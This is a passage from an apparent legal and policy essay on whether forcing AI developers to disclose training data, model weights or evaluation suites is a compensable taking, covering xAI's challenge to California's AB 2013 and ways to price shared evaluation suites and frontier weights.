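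Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that this argument fits public disclosure less well because when a law makes a company publish a secret, the secret disappears and nobody acquires the property. He knows of no case in which a company has won a per se claim over a trade secret. An order to deliver weights to a named rival is closer to the usual kind of seizure, since the rival would receive a valuable asset that remained secret from everyone else.

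The government could reply that the developer keeps its own copy and can still sell access to the model, whereas the raisin growers lost their raisins. It could also cite *Monsanto*, where the EPA used a company's data to help competitors and the Court still looked mainly at the company's expectations.

Much could then depend on whether permission to sell an AI model is a benefit that the government can attach conditions to. The government argued in *Horne* that growers accepted its terms by choosing to sell raisins, much as Monsanto had by registering pesticides. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the comparison: "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A frontier model that could help someone build a biological weapon seems closer to the pesticide. But *Monsanto* concerned studies of the product's dangers, and a model's weights contain far more than a regulator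 needs to judge its safety.

Access for vetted researchers is easier to defend. The Court noted in *Cedar Point* that health and safety inspections generally remain lawful. A researcher who studies a model on the developer's servers and promises confidentiality is more like an inspector than a new owner. The developer would also have a weaker claim under *Penn Central*, because it keeps the weights and the secret.

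Even if a court found a taking, the government might not have to pay. Musser points out that governments can sometimes take property without payment in an emergency, and that states have traditionally had more freedom to regulate property to protect public health. He thinks these principles might cover an order to reveal safety-testing procedures, though no court has decided this.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

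xAI is using some of these arguments to challenge California's AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, including the data's sources and approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. The law applies to models released since the start of 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

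xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and published a brief summary the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs without suing, as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. If California accepts those summaries, xAI will find it harder to show that compliance requires it to reveal anything valuable.

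In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI asked a federal court to suspend enforcement while the case continues. It argued that publication would be a per se taking because publication would end its right to keep others from using its secrets. It also relied on the *Penn Central* factors. xAI had started investing in its data in early 2023, a year before legislators introduced the bill, and said that competitors could use the disclosures to copy its models. It argued that consumers care about how a model performs and would gain little from details of its training.

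Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would reveal much. A developer with a valuable method of filtering data can disclose that it filters data without explaining how. He also questions whether xAI could reasonably have expected secrecy in an industry so new that legislators had barely begun to regulate it. xAI's claim may be strongest for older models, because a company can avoid future duties by leaving the California market but cannot undo a release from 2022.

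Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that information about datasets could be a trade secret but found xAI's claims too general. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. A developer ordered to hand over its weights would not have this problem, because it could identify exactly what it stood to lose.

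xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from being made to speak as well as from censorship. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. California replies that the summaries are commercial speech, which gets less protection. Bernal agreed that they probably are, because they help people choose between products. The state must then show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and does not go further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but a company needs to show that it is likely to win before a court will suspend a law. He also rejected, for now, a claim that terms such as "dataset" are too vague.

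xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. On 9 November that court issued a ruling on two climate laws that could affect the outcome. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that California can require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The judges found that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment: reporting the emissions of suppliers and customers, and publishing judgements about future climate risks.

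AB 2013 mostly asks for facts about a developer's own product, so it resembles the requirement that survived. A law that made developers publish predictions about catastrophic risks might be more vulnerable. At the hearing in xAI's case on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of the company's arguments, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

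The case matters for safety research partly because training data affects what a model can do. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports California in the case, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best protection against misuse of AI to make biological and other weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done this without information about the data, but a summary general enough to protect trade secrets may be too vague to show it.

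The First Amendment may offer developers less help against an order to hand over weights. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. However, they were considering whether the government could restrict a model's release, and the law on software as speech is unsettled. If they are right, a developer resisting an order to hand over weights would have to rely mainly on the Takings Clause.

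### Pricing a shared evaluation suite

Any law that requires payment needs a way to set the amount. Suppose developer A spends $6 million on an evaluation suite, and a law lets developers B and C use it. Otherwise, B, a large developer, would have spent $5 million on similar tests, and C, a small one, would have spent $1 million on simpler tests.

An arbitrator could divide the cost equally among the users, as companies often do under REACH, so that each would owe $2 million. C would refuse, because it could buy adequate tests for $1 million, and A and B would then owe $3 million each. Alternatively, the arbitrator could charge B and C half of what each saves.

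| | Equal share of the cost | Half of the user's saving |
|---|---|---|
| **B pays** | $3 million | $2.5 million |
| **C pays** | Nothing, because it does not take part | $0.5 million |
| **A receives** | $3 million | $3 million |
| **Developers using the suite** | 2 | 3 |

A receives the same amount either way, but basing the charge on what a user saves brings in another user. Under the same formula, a university that could never have afforded to build its own suite could use this one for almost nothing.

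Each user's savings are hard to determine. If B persuaded the arbitrator that it would have spent only $3 million on its own tests, its payment would fall to $1.5 million. A's costs are easier to check because A has invoices and payroll records, although A might try to include unrelated work.

Cost sharing can also leave out the cost of failed attempts. If A had spent another $3 million on suites that did not work, an equal split of the full $9 million would be $4.5 million each, and B would still save money by taking part. An arbitrator who counted only the successful suite would leave A to pay for all the failures and give A less reason to try again.

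These problems are manageable for an evaluation suite, because its costs are fairly easy to identify and a pricing error would amount to a few million dollars. The law could also give the maker a short period of exclusive use. FIFRA gives ten years, which would be far too long for tests that may be obsolete in two.

### Why the same formulas fail for frontier weights

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on the final training run for a frontier model and $600 million on experiments, failed runs and data. Much of the $600 million will also help it build later models. A rival required to pay half the cost of the weights would owe $100 million if the arbitrator counted only the final run and $400 million if the arbitrator counted all the spending, and accountants could defend many figures in between.

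Compensation based on a share of the rival's gain would be even less certain. The rival might gain $2 million by using the weights to test its own safeguards, or $150 million by using them to serve customers. If it owed half its gain, the payment would be $1 million in the first case and $75 million in the second. The owner could not easily check how the rival had used the weights.

The Constitution requires a different measure from both formulas. American courts base just compensation on what the owner loses, usually the market value of the property, and not on the recipient's gain or the owner's past spending. The developer in the earlier patent example would lose $200 million in sales to a rival with a copy of its model, far more than either estimate based on the rival's gain. But that loss is itself a forecast that depends on when a better model appears. Developers rarely sell copies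 of their best weights, so there are few market prices to compare it with.

A possible leak adds to the uncertainty, because the rival might not be able to pay for the developer's loss. An arbitrator could add a charge for this risk, but nobody has reliable figures for how often a company would lose such a file. Paying the developer would also not help people harmed by misuse of the leaked model.

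Hosted access is much easier to price, because the developer mainly provides computing power and staff time. At the rate used earlier, a week on 25 GPUs would cost about $52,000, and the wages of the supervising staff would be on record. An arbitrator could check the bill, though a university might still need a grant to pay it.
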